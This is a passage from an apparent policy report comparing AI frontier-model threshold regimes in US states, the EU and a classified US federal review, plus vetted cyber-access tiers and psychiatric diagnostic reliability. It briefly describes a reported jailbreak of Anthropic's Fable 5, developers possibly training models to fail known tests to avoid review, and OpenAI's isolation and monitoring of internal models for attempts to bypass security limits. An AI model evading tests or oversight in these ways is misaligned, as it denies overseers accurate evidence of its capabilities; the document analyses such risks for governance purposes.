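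New York nearly chose a different approach. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with critical harm defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage. A court could have held a developer responsible for violating this ban even if it had fully followed its own framework. The same standard would have applied to every large developer, though companies and judges would have argued for years about what "unreasonable" meant.

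Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's, with the same compute trigger and essentially the same definition of catastrophic risk. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million. Illinois has since passed SB 315, which also combines safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports.

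The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report on the three laws, defends this approach, arguing that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules. The history of CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, supports that view. If a legislature had copied the April 2026 wording into law, many models would already have crossed the legal threshold, on Anthropic's literal reading of that wording. Anthropic replaced the wording in a few weeks, but amending a statute can take a year or more.

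*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an arrangement in which the state trusts companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. Much depends on choices California is still making, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be.

The level of detail matters most for thresholds. If officials accept "significantly help" as a full description, they will have nothing to check a verdict against. They could expect a developer to state who the novice is, what the baseline is and how many tokens the model may use in a test. California would then be making each company's threshold clear enough to enforce, without setting the threshold itself. Someone would still have to check the verdicts, and SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside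 assessors but not to hire any. Ziosi and her co-authors say the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

### European categories, company tiers

The EU's AI Act puts a general-purpose model in its "systemic risk" class if the model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, though the provider can try to rebut the presumption. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would normally bring its developer extra duties under the EU law but none under SB 53.

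Compute only determines whether a provider has to look for danger. A provider that does must evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to do this. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, has to show the European Commission another adequate way of complying with the act.

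The code names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyber offence
- loss of human control over a model
- harmful manipulation of people

This restores categories that companies had dropped from their own policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold and no longer covers nuclear weapons, and OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. Both companies have to assess all four categories for Europe.

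Within each category, a signatory defines its own risk tiers or, if tiers are unsuitable, other criteria. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The signatory must also explain how it decides whether the risk at a given tier is acceptable, and may go ahead with the model only if the risk is acceptable.

OpenAI decided in September that Astra had met the Critical level for cybersecurity, the top of its published scale. If the company uses the same scale in Europe, the requirement for an unreached tier means it now needs a tier above Critical. The requirement is sensible, because a scale whose top level has been reached can't distinguish the next model from Astra.

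The code requires companies to discuss the same dangers but lets them set their tiers at different levels. Suppose one signatory's middle tier for cyber offence begins when a model completes a simulated network attack in one run out of ten, and another's begins at five out of ten. A model that succeeds in two runs out of ten reaches the first company's middle tier but not the second's. Both companies have followed the code, because it requires each company's tiers to be measurable but doesn't require them to match another company's.

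Europe does have one advantage over a collection of company policies, because a single body can compare companies' tiers and ask a company why its own are so high. Signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, while the public may see only summaries. The office has had more leverage since August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover that comes to €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

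### A threshold that only the government can read

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gives several agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

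The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A participating company can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The company and the government choose those partners together.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) points out that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model. It also warns that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to join or if officials draw the criteria too narrowly.

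The White House finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, points out that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not, so the administration chose to withhold it.

Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended briefings at the White House on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they said the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining those capabilities or risks. Officials from several agencies take part in the review, during which the company keeps the model in a secure environment, limits its own employees' access and logs who uses it.

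"State-of-the-art" has the same weakness as Europe's comparison with the most advanced models. A model can be state-of-the-art in March and ordinary by September, even though its ability to break into a power company hasn't changed. The term identifies the newest models, which are probably the ones officials most want to see, but it doesn't mark a level of danger.

The exclusion of open models is harder to defend. Anterola and colleagues assumed that downloadable weights would create twice as much exposure as public access. Even if that number is far off, nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it, whereas a developer can withdraw a closed model later. The weeks before an open model's release are therefore the government's only chance to act on what it finds. Officials may have seen this problem, since Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that they were considering extending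 the framework to open models.

Even the companies at the briefings have only a partial record of the rules. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that industry had sent back changes to a draft, but the White House did not let anyone scan or photograph the final version, so companies were working largely from memory. If Google's and Anthropic's staff remember "national security risk" differently, they cannot check the wording.

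The framework was still private on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still private on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers among the things outsiders could not establish. It does not appear to have been released by early December.

A separate accord between the White House and six companies has produced more public detail. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would each hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The standards concern controls inside companies, such as keeping models from getting into systems unexpectedly. They don't specify how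 capable a model has to be before the NSA considers it covered.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration acted against Fable 5, a new Anthropic model for the general public, without using the process the order had set up. Fable 5 had the same underlying capabilities as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered to a much smaller group, but it had more filters and other safeguards.

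On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The Commerce Department sent the letter, according to a US official cited in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Export controls depend on who receives a technology, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

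The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. Officials described it only verbally. It essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. When Anthropic reviewed a demonstration, it found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass.

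Anthropic's defence depends on the baseline. A jailbreak that exposes what GPT-5.5 does anyway adds no risk compared with other models on the market that June, but it might add a good deal compared with a world without such models. Always using the first baseline leads to risk creep, and the government would have had good reason to object to that. However, the government never published the comparison it was making.

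The government's worry may have been reasonable. Fable was roughly Mythos with stronger safeguards, so a bypass that worked widely would have given the public something close to Mythos. In that case, the trivial flaws in the demonstration would matter less than what the same bypass could do next. Anthropic replied that testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours on Fable without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of abilities. Anthropic's account is the only detailed one, and the company had a product to defend. The government may have had evidence that it did not share.

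No published threshold covered the evidence, whatever it was. The capability thresholds in company frameworks concern what a model can do, and the order's benchmark was also meant to measure cyber capabilities. The June decision was apparently about how well safeguards held. Anthropic thinks every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses and argued that applying the same standard to all developers would stop new releases across the industry. If Anthropic is right about the weaknesses, the discovery of a jailbreak can't serve as a threshold, because every model would cross it.

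The government did not reveal a standard when it ended the suspension either. In late June it let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Another developer could not test its own model for alignment in that sense.

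Anthropic promised to give the government access to future frontier models before release. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common score for jailbreak severity and a shared plan for responding to jailbreaks. If such a score had existed on 12 June, officials could have named the level they had found and the level they would tolerate, and Anthropic could have disputed either one.

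### GPT-5.6 Sol under three sets of rules

Two weeks after the suspension, on 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners and gave their names to the government. It did so at the administration's request, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). TechSpot (2026) reports that the request followed concerns from the White House's cyber and science offices, and that it was unclear what made a customer eligible. Officials approved customers one at a time, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026).

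OpenAI had reported that Sol was below the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. The same evidence has quite different consequences under each set of rules. The table assumes that Sol's training exceeded both compute triggers, as a leading model's almost certainly did in 2026.

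| Rules | What decides the category | Result for Sol | What OpenAI has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | OpenAI's own thresholds | below Critical | apply the safeguards it promised for that level and publish a summary of its assessment |
| EU AI Act and code | compute, then OpenAI's own tiers | systemic risk, whatever its cyber scores | assess all four named risks, decide whether they are acceptable and report to the AI Office |
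| Executive Order 14409 | the NSA's classified threshold | not public | nothing compulsory; up to 30 days of government access if OpenAI takes part |

Once New York's law takes effect, it will work much like California's. The federal row is hypothetical for June because the agencies still had five weeks to finish the benchmark. The limited preview isn't in the table because none of these rules led to it.

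If Sol had produced a complete attack on both browsers in the tests, OpenAI might have had to declare it Critical and apply the stricter safeguards in its own framework, which California could enforce. In Europe, Sol would probably have moved up a tier, and OpenAI would have had to decide again whether the risk was acceptable. Nobody outside the government could predict the NSA's answer, whether or not the attacks had succeeded.

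Or suppose the test results had been the same, but OpenAI had made Sol's weights downloadable. The Californian and European duties would still apply. The federal framework, as the attendees described it, would no longer cover Sol, even though the government would have lost any chance of limiting who used it.

OpenAI's post also says that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people may use a model or combine it with other tools, and that this uncertainty was one reason for the phased release. Sol might therefore have had a restricted launch even without the request. But OpenAI objected to this kind of government access becoming "the long-term default", and wanted a process it could repeat for future models.

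Some critics concluded that the voluntary scheme was already compulsory in practice. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the day Sol launched, the Foundation for American Innovation interpreted the two June cases together as a system of government preapproval. The Center for American Progress, on the other side of American politics, took a similar view of the August framework in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

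The order states that it creates no licence or preclearance requirement, but this applies only to its section on frontier models, and another section preserves agencies' existing powers. The order therefore contradicts them less than it seems to. Commerce did not need it to act against Fable. OpenAI had seen a competitor lose its best product overnight, so it could reasonably have felt compelled to comply with a polite request. Two cases are not yet a system, but they give developers reason to wonder what officials will object to next, and developers cannot work that out from the published thresholds.

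### The argument over secrecy

The case for classifying a benchmark is strongest for its test tasks. If the tasks were public, a developer could train a model on them, by accident or on purpose, and the scores would no longer show what the model could do with a new target. OpenAI had this concern about Astra's score on ExploitBench. A developer hoping to avoid review could also train its model to fail the known tasks. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, classification also makes it harder for adversaries to reverse-engineer the benchmark. Publishing an intelligence agency's tasks may also reveal which weaknesses it knows about and which methods it uses.

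These are good reasons to hide the tasks, but weaker reasons to hide how well a model has to do on them. The UK's AI Security Institute has published the number of steps in its simulated network attack, the token budget and the scores, and OpenAI publishes the wording of its cyber thresholds. Suppose a developer knows that a model is covered if it can take over a defended network unaided. To avoid coverage, the developer still has to build a model that can't do this, or hide the ability from testers who use unfamiliar tasks.

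Fear of gaming is also a slightly strange reason for secrecy in a voluntary scheme, since a developer that wants to avoid the 30-day review can decline to hand over its model. The developer cannot decline the designation, however. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, noted in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that the NSA applies the label "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest".

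The main problem with secrecy is that outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA applies its threshold consistently. Two companies with equally capable models could get different answers by chance alone, just as repeated runs of the simulated network attack can give different results. The unlucky company might not learn that its rival got a different answer. If the threshold and the results were public, it could point to the rival's model and ask for a second test.

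The director of the NSA both approves the standard and judges models by it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes bringing in research centres that already do classified work for the Defense Department, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. They have secure facilities, take no money from the developers and could check the benchmark without publishing it. The government would still make the final decision. The proposal is sensible, but the centres would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers, because they depend on the Defense Department for money and the NSA is part of that department.

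Secrecy also makes planning difficult, especially for small companies. A developer that wants to give its first partners a model on 1 March 2027 would have to hand it to the government by 30 January to allow the full 30 days. It can't tell whether that is necessary without knowing whether the model is likely to be covered. Google can ask the people it sent to the briefing, but a company that was not invited would face what Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* called a "complicated choice" about joining a scheme it has not read. Developers of open models had little part in the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A coalition of groups from left and right has asked for the framework to be published.

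Some critics would prefer to move the work out of the NSA rather than make the NSA more open. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress and co-sponsor of a bill on federal oversight, wants it done in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that Congress define each agency's role by law and give the lead on evaluation to CAISI, the government's existing AI testing centre. CAISI has already published results for individual models, so outsiders would have something to compare a verdict with.

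Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a compromise that would need no new agency. The government would keep its tests classified but publish a screen, based on compute or capability, that developers could use to see whether to expect a review. The screen would have to be fairly broad to catch smaller models that turn out to be good at hacking, so some companies would submit harmless models. That seems acceptable if it lets developers plan. Publishing the screen would not make the NSA's decisions easier to check, so the government would also need something like the research centres.

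Secrecy may also reduce the public evidence on thresholds elsewhere. One question Conner lists as unanswered is whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Much of the best public evidence on whether cyber tests give consistent results comes from the UK's institute. If American rules delayed or stopped its access to new models, researchers would lose one of the few outside measurements for judging whether any threshold, including the NSA's, is set at the right level.

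## What the categories tell those who deploy the models

OpenAI's Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra for cybersecurity describes what the model could do in tests meant to bring out its full ability. A company that buys access to Astra gets the model as part of a larger system, with filters on its answers, tools it can use, a particular set of customers and sometimes further training. Any of these can make the system more or less dangerous than the rating indicates.

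### From the tested model to the deployed system

Safeguards can completely change a model's test results. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten multi-stage cyber operations, with the safeguards it applies to different groups of customers. The model had five attempts at each operation. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the counts below, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives the rate without safeguards.

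| Safeguards | Attempts with a block | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| those for ordinary customers | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| those for Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| those for Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| none | – | 67.6% |

Anterola and colleagues propose a rule under which a single completed run is enough to put a system above the threshold. If a regulator used a similar rule, Opus 5.5 would be below the threshold for ordinary customers and above it for the two vetted groups, although the model is the same.

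Rating a model without its filters is still useful because filters can fail, as Anthropic's did on its contractors' platforms. A user can also try more than once. If each attempt under Defense Access has an 8 per cent chance of success, ten attempts have a 57 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.92¹⁰). But repeated blocks also give Anthropic a reason to look at the customer's account.

Tools usually make a system more dangerous. In the UK institute's simulated network attack, the model starts with access to the network, and a company gives an AI agent the same kind of access when it connects the agent to its internal systems. The company may also give the agent passwords and a larger token budget than the testers allowed. A model that fell short of a threshold in the test could then reach it in use without being changed.

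A model's customers affect the consequences of its abilities, but not the abilities themselves. A change of customers can therefore move a model across Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, which concerns added harm, but not across OpenAI's, which concern ability. A model may stay below DeepMind's threshold when forty security engineers use it at one company, but cross it when offered on a public website.

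Further training can raise the ability itself. OpenAI made GPT-5.6-Cyber by training GPT-5.6 Sol to find unknown flaws and combine them into working attacks. Sol was below Critical because it had built no complete browser attack by itself. According to Business Today's *OpenAI makes GPT 5.6 cyber less restricted for trusted cybersecurity researchers*, researchers using GPT-5.6-Cyber found two unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could reportedly combine to escape the browser's protections. This shows that Sol's classification is a poor guide to the retrained model, though it doesn't show that GPT-5.6-Cyber is Critical, since people were helping it. OpenAI can at least test a model it has retrained, and it published a separate system card for GPT-5.6-Cyber's successor, GPT‑6 Cyber, in November 2026.

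### Who gets more than the public version

The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI gives approved customers models with fewer refusals through a programme called Daybreak. Anthropic does the same through its Cyber Verification Program, which it expanded in October 2026. Both programmes include penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points.

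| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | organisations and individual adults | defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking patches | identity or business check; individuals need a physical security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | organisations | adds penetration testing and developing exploits | separate approval and stronger verification |
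| Anthropic, Defense | organisations, and individuals with a record of reporting flaws | investigating incidents, analysing malware and flaws | reply within a few days |
| Anthropic, Red Team | organisations | adds penetration testing and simulated attacks | review of up to a few weeks |
| Anthropic, Specialized | a few organisations authorised to test high-risk systems | adds tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | review together with the US government |

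OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes how a company applies for access. The company fills in a form, and a verification firm called Persona checks that the business is what it claims to be. OpenAI then decides whether the company is suitable. Even after approval, the extra abilities stay off until an administrator turns them on for particular staff or projects. Companies with Red access must enforce single sign-on, so that staff log in through one system the company controls. The strongest model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs another approval and by default accepts requests only from internet addresses on an approved list.

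Applicants to Anthropic's programme describe their security work, prove who they are and attest to the security controls for their tier. Anthropic normally requires them to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. Some work is off limits whatever the customer's status. In a letter that the software company Fintable (2026) put online, Anthropic states that developing ransomware is not eligible.

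Both companies limit customers to systems they own or have permission to test. OpenAI also forbids them to resell Daybreak access or build it into a product. Firms that want to do either must join a separate partner programme. Accenture, IBM and Cisco were among the partners in August, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*.

According to OpenAI's guide to Daybreak, Astra keeps its standard safeguards for customers in the Blue tier and refuses less only for those in the Red tier, while GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna already refuse less for Blue customers. The Critical verdict does not seem to explain this difference, because OpenAI treats GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol the same way as Astra, and the guide never uses the words "High" or "Critical". OpenAI is also working on a less restricted Astra for Blue customers, which would let them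 do more with the model while the verdict stayed the same.

The category also does little to help customers choose between models. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that OpenAI claims GPT-6 Cyber does better than Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse. OpenAI's scale has no level above Critical to mark the difference.

Anthropic's programme is better evidence that access tiers can work without thresholds. The company has no cyber threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, yet it gives customers much the same instructions as OpenAI does. A security firm can learn what it may do from either company's list of tiers, though only OpenAI's list is based on a judgement about whether a model has reached a threshold.

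### Whether the tiers separate anything

The difference between tiers can be much smaller than their names suggest. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports OpenAI's August figures, in which ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests in a set of cyber tasks, Sol with Daybreak Blue completed 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. TechRadar could not verify the figures.

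Whether this is a failure depends on what the requests were. If they were the usual requests of defenders analysing code or looking for flaws, as TechRadar describes them, Blue would be nearly useless for the work it is meant to do. Business Today calls them advanced cybersecurity requests, and if that is right, Blue may be blocking roughly what OpenAI intended. According to a TechCrunch report summarised by The Vanguard USA, some security researchers have complained that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use downloadable models without safeguards.

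Vetted access seems to help those who get it. Between April and July 2026, the partners in Project Glasswing, the Anthropic scheme that became part of the new programme, used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified flaws in their software. ETV Bharat reports that the figures come from 33 survey reports and that the organisations sorted their findings differently. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* adds that Anthropic expects the real effect to be at least five times greater. Nobody knows how many of these flaws attackers would have found, but fixing even a small share of the serious ones in time could have prevented costly attacks.

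### A cloud reseller, a bank and a hospital

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model rated High, and during development as well if the model is rated Critical. A deployer that sees a Critical rating therefore learns what OpenAI had to do, but has to work out for itself what it should do.

A cloud reseller can mostly leave the interpretation to the developer. Companies can get Daybreak through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, but they still need OpenAI's approval. The coding tool Cursor directs its enterprise customers to apply to Anthropic's programme, according to a copy of its documentation on Tech Dev Notes (2026). The reseller needs a list of approved customers, which the verdict doesn't provide.

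What a customer gets can still depend on the reseller's own arrangements. Anthropic admits Bedrock customers to its programme only if they have Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets companies keep data in their own cloud storage while safeguards against misuse stay in place. Anthropic had not released it as of early October, so a security team on Bedrock would have had to wait, while an identical team that bought the same model directly from Anthropic could apply at once. The verdict would matter more to a reseller that stored a copy of the model's weights, because anyone who stole them could use the model without the developer's checks.

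For a bank, "Critical" is first of all a warning about attackers. If Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems, criminals may soon have similar tools, and the bank should expect less time to fix its software. To test its defences with Astra, the bank needs Red access, which lets it use the model on its own systems but not sell the service to clients. To test interbank transfer systems with Claude, it would need Anthropic's Specialized tier, so even a British bank would apparently have to undergo a review involving the American government.

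British financial regulators addressed the first of these problems in a 2026 joint statement. According to Maddox, Lee and Hirst, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, the statement introduced no new requirements. The regulators expect firms to handle AI-enabled attacks under the existing rules of the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England on governance, risk management and keeping services running. They also expect boards to understand how frontier AI speeds up the discovery of flaws and improves attempts to trick staff. The lawyers recommend better lists of what the firm owns, tighter access controls, faster patching and rehearsals in which an attacker uses several flaws at once across connected suppliers.

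None of the measures in the lawyers' account depends on a developer's thresholds. This is probably wise, since a bank with an unpatched server is vulnerable whether the attacker's model is rated High or has no rating, and the advice won't go out of date when a developer rewords its policy. But the advice gives a bank little idea of when to hurry. Suppose a bank takes 30 days to fix a serious flaw, and attackers have usually taken 60 days to exploit one. If a new model cuts their time to 10 days, the bank needs to know that week. A threshold that marked this change and meant the same thing at every developer would be useful. OpenAI's verdict on Astra comes fairly close, but it applies only to OpenAI's models.

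A hospital may find the verdict harder to use than the bank does. If it wants Astra to summarise patients' records, a cyber rating doesn't measure how often the summaries are wrong. The hospital might avoid a suitable model because its rating sounds alarming, or assume that the model is safe because the public version refuses to help hackers. Its main cyber risk comes from the systems it connects to the model. An assistant that can read one patient's notes is much less worrying than one that controls the appointment system and the pharmacy, even if both run on the same model.

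The hospital could apply for Daybreak Blue and use GPT-6 Sol to look for flaws in its own systems, but its security staff would have to find time to fix them. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure organisations and nonprofits to apply for subsidised access but does not guarantee it. A hospital with no security staff might understand and accept the Critical verdict but be unable to act on it.

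Surveys or interviews would be the most direct way to learn whether deployers consult the categories at all. Indirect evidence suggests that admission to a programme matters more to them. NopSec, a firm that helps companies manage flaws in their software, presented its acceptance into Anthropic's programme to its customers as a mark of responsible practice. One advertisement is thin evidence, but a firm has a clear reason to prefer this label, because it describes the firm, while a category describes only the model. Kale (2026), in *The waitlist is not the control*, warns that a vendor's approval does not make a business ready to use such a model. A check on a company's identity and purpose doesn't establish that anyone there will review what the model does.

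### Duties that depend on the stage

In November 2026, OpenAI described safeguards for three stages of a model's life, starting with research. These apply alongside the levels in its framework. According to IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, OpenAI now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection and behind several layers of isolation. It has also built a system called Control Room that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

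In the second stage, OpenAI's own staff use the model and can connect it to the internet and to the company's messages, code and internal systems. Isolating the model is no longer practical, so OpenAI relies more on its alignment (its tendency to do what its developers intend) and on real-time monitoring, especially for attempts to get round security limits or send confidential data outside the company. In the third stage, OpenAI releases the model to customers, and the concern is misuse and misbehaviour on a large scale.

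A rule tied to a stage of development has a clear advantage over a capability threshold because it applies even when the developer has underestimated the model. Nobody has to establish that a model is Critical before keeping it off the internet during training. The isolation can still fail, as it did on 20 September, when a configuration error gave a model in training limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

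Deployers could borrow the idea. A bank that gives an agent access to its messages, code and servers faces much the same risks as OpenAI does in the second stage. It could require monitoring and a way to shut the agent down whenever it grants that kind of access, whatever the model's rating. OpenAI's three stages don't do this for the bank, since they count all use outside the company as one stage, external deployment, whether a student is asking Astra for help with an essay or a bank is running it on its servers.

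### When the deployer has the weights

Once a deployer has downloaded a model's weights, the developer can no longer monitor that copy, repair its safeguards or cut off access to it. The deployer may train the model on new data, compress it to run on cheaper machines, merge it with another model or pass it on to others who alter it again. Any verdict the developer published applied to the model before these changes, and nobody has to issue a new one.

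Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, conclude that testing the original model reveals little about its altered versions. They cite studies from 2023, including one in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 using less than $200 of computing.

These studies show that a verdict on a model's safeguards stops being reliable after release, but they are weaker evidence that a verdict on its capabilities does. If testers measured a model's knowledge of virology with its refusals already off, someone who removes the refusals later gains nothing that the test missed. A capability verdict goes out of date when someone adds ability, for instance by training the model on specialist data. Compressing a model may even reduce its ability. A deployer that has altered a model therefore needs to know which kind of test the developer ran and which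 kind of change it has made, though few hospitals could then repeat the tests.

Toh and Jain propose that an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, should decide who may have access to each system. They sort systems into three tiers. Systems for learning are deliberately limited, and anyone may download them. Systems for research and development come with registration and identity checks that get stricter as the systems get more capable. Only vetted organisations may use frontier systems, and nobody may publish their weights. The body would rate each system on capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its purpose and demonstrated safety (S). The highest rating decides the tier:

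T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

This reflects some of the differences between a model and a deployed system. A middling model that runs for days with authority to act on outside systems would move towards the frontier tier because of its autonomy. A company also couldn't get a dangerous system into the lowest tier by calling it educational.

But the tiers have the same problems as the thresholds. Toh and Jain give no numerical cut-offs and draw the line between the second and third tiers mainly with dangerous-capability tests, in keeping with developers' existing thresholds. An institute would still have to choose between OpenAI's cyber threshold and DeepMind's. Taking the highest of four ratings also makes it more likely that a system is placed in too high a tier. Suppose a system belongs in the lowest tier and each rating independently has a 10 per cent chance of being too high. The chance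 that at least one is too high is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent.

Astra fits the scheme badly. As a frontier system, it would be open only to vetted organisations, so the public would lose access to it even for writing letters. The institute could instead treat the filtered public version as a separate, less capable system. Toh and Jain don't choose between these options. The second is closer to what OpenAI does now, but the tier would then depend on how well the filters work, and the institute would have to keep testing them.

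Toh and Jain acknowledge that restricting frontier systems concentrates power, and that some developers will publish their weights anyway. The value of the top tier therefore depends on how far downloadable models lag behind the restricted ones. A two-year lag gives defenders with vetted access that long to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools, but if the lag is only two months, many defenders could spend most of it waiting for approval.

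## How other fields test their categories, and a design for AI thresholds

Most of the evidence on whether AI thresholds keep their meaning comes from work done for other purposes. Companies publish verdicts, institutes publish scores, and outsiders compare what they can. Psychiatrists and software security researchers have a similar problem, and some have measured it directly by giving different people the same case and counting how often they agree.

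### Two clinicians, one patient

The DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, contains written descriptions of diagnoses that thousands of clinicians apply without consulting one another. Before publishing the fifth edition in 2013, the association tested a number of diagnoses at 11 medical centres. According to *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (2013), 279 clinicians took part and 2,246 patients enrolled. More than 86 per cent of the patients had two interviews with different clinicians, between four hours and two weeks apart, so few would have recovered or developed a new disorder in between. The clinicians did not know the earlier diagnoses and had only the kind of training that any clinician could get after publication.

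*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* gives the results as kappa, a measure on which 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. Of the 23 diagnoses, 14 scored at least 0.4, which the researchers called good or very good. Six scored between 0.2 and 0.4 ("questionable") and three scored below 0.2 ("unacceptable"). These are some of the results for adults:

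| Diagnosis | Kappa, all centres | Lowest centre | Highest centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Mild neurocognitive disorder | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder | about 0 | −0.04 | 0.19 |

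All the centres used the same text, yet for four of these six diagnoses the highest kappa was more than twice the lowest. Good agreement among one developer's staff would therefore be weak evidence that a regulator's staff would also agree with one another. The severity of the cases seems to matter too. A proposed childhood diagnosis, disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, had a kappa of 0.49 at a centre that saw mostly inpatients, but 0.06 and 0.11 at two centres that saw mostly outpatients. AI assessors might similarly agree about models far past a threshold and disagree about those close to it.

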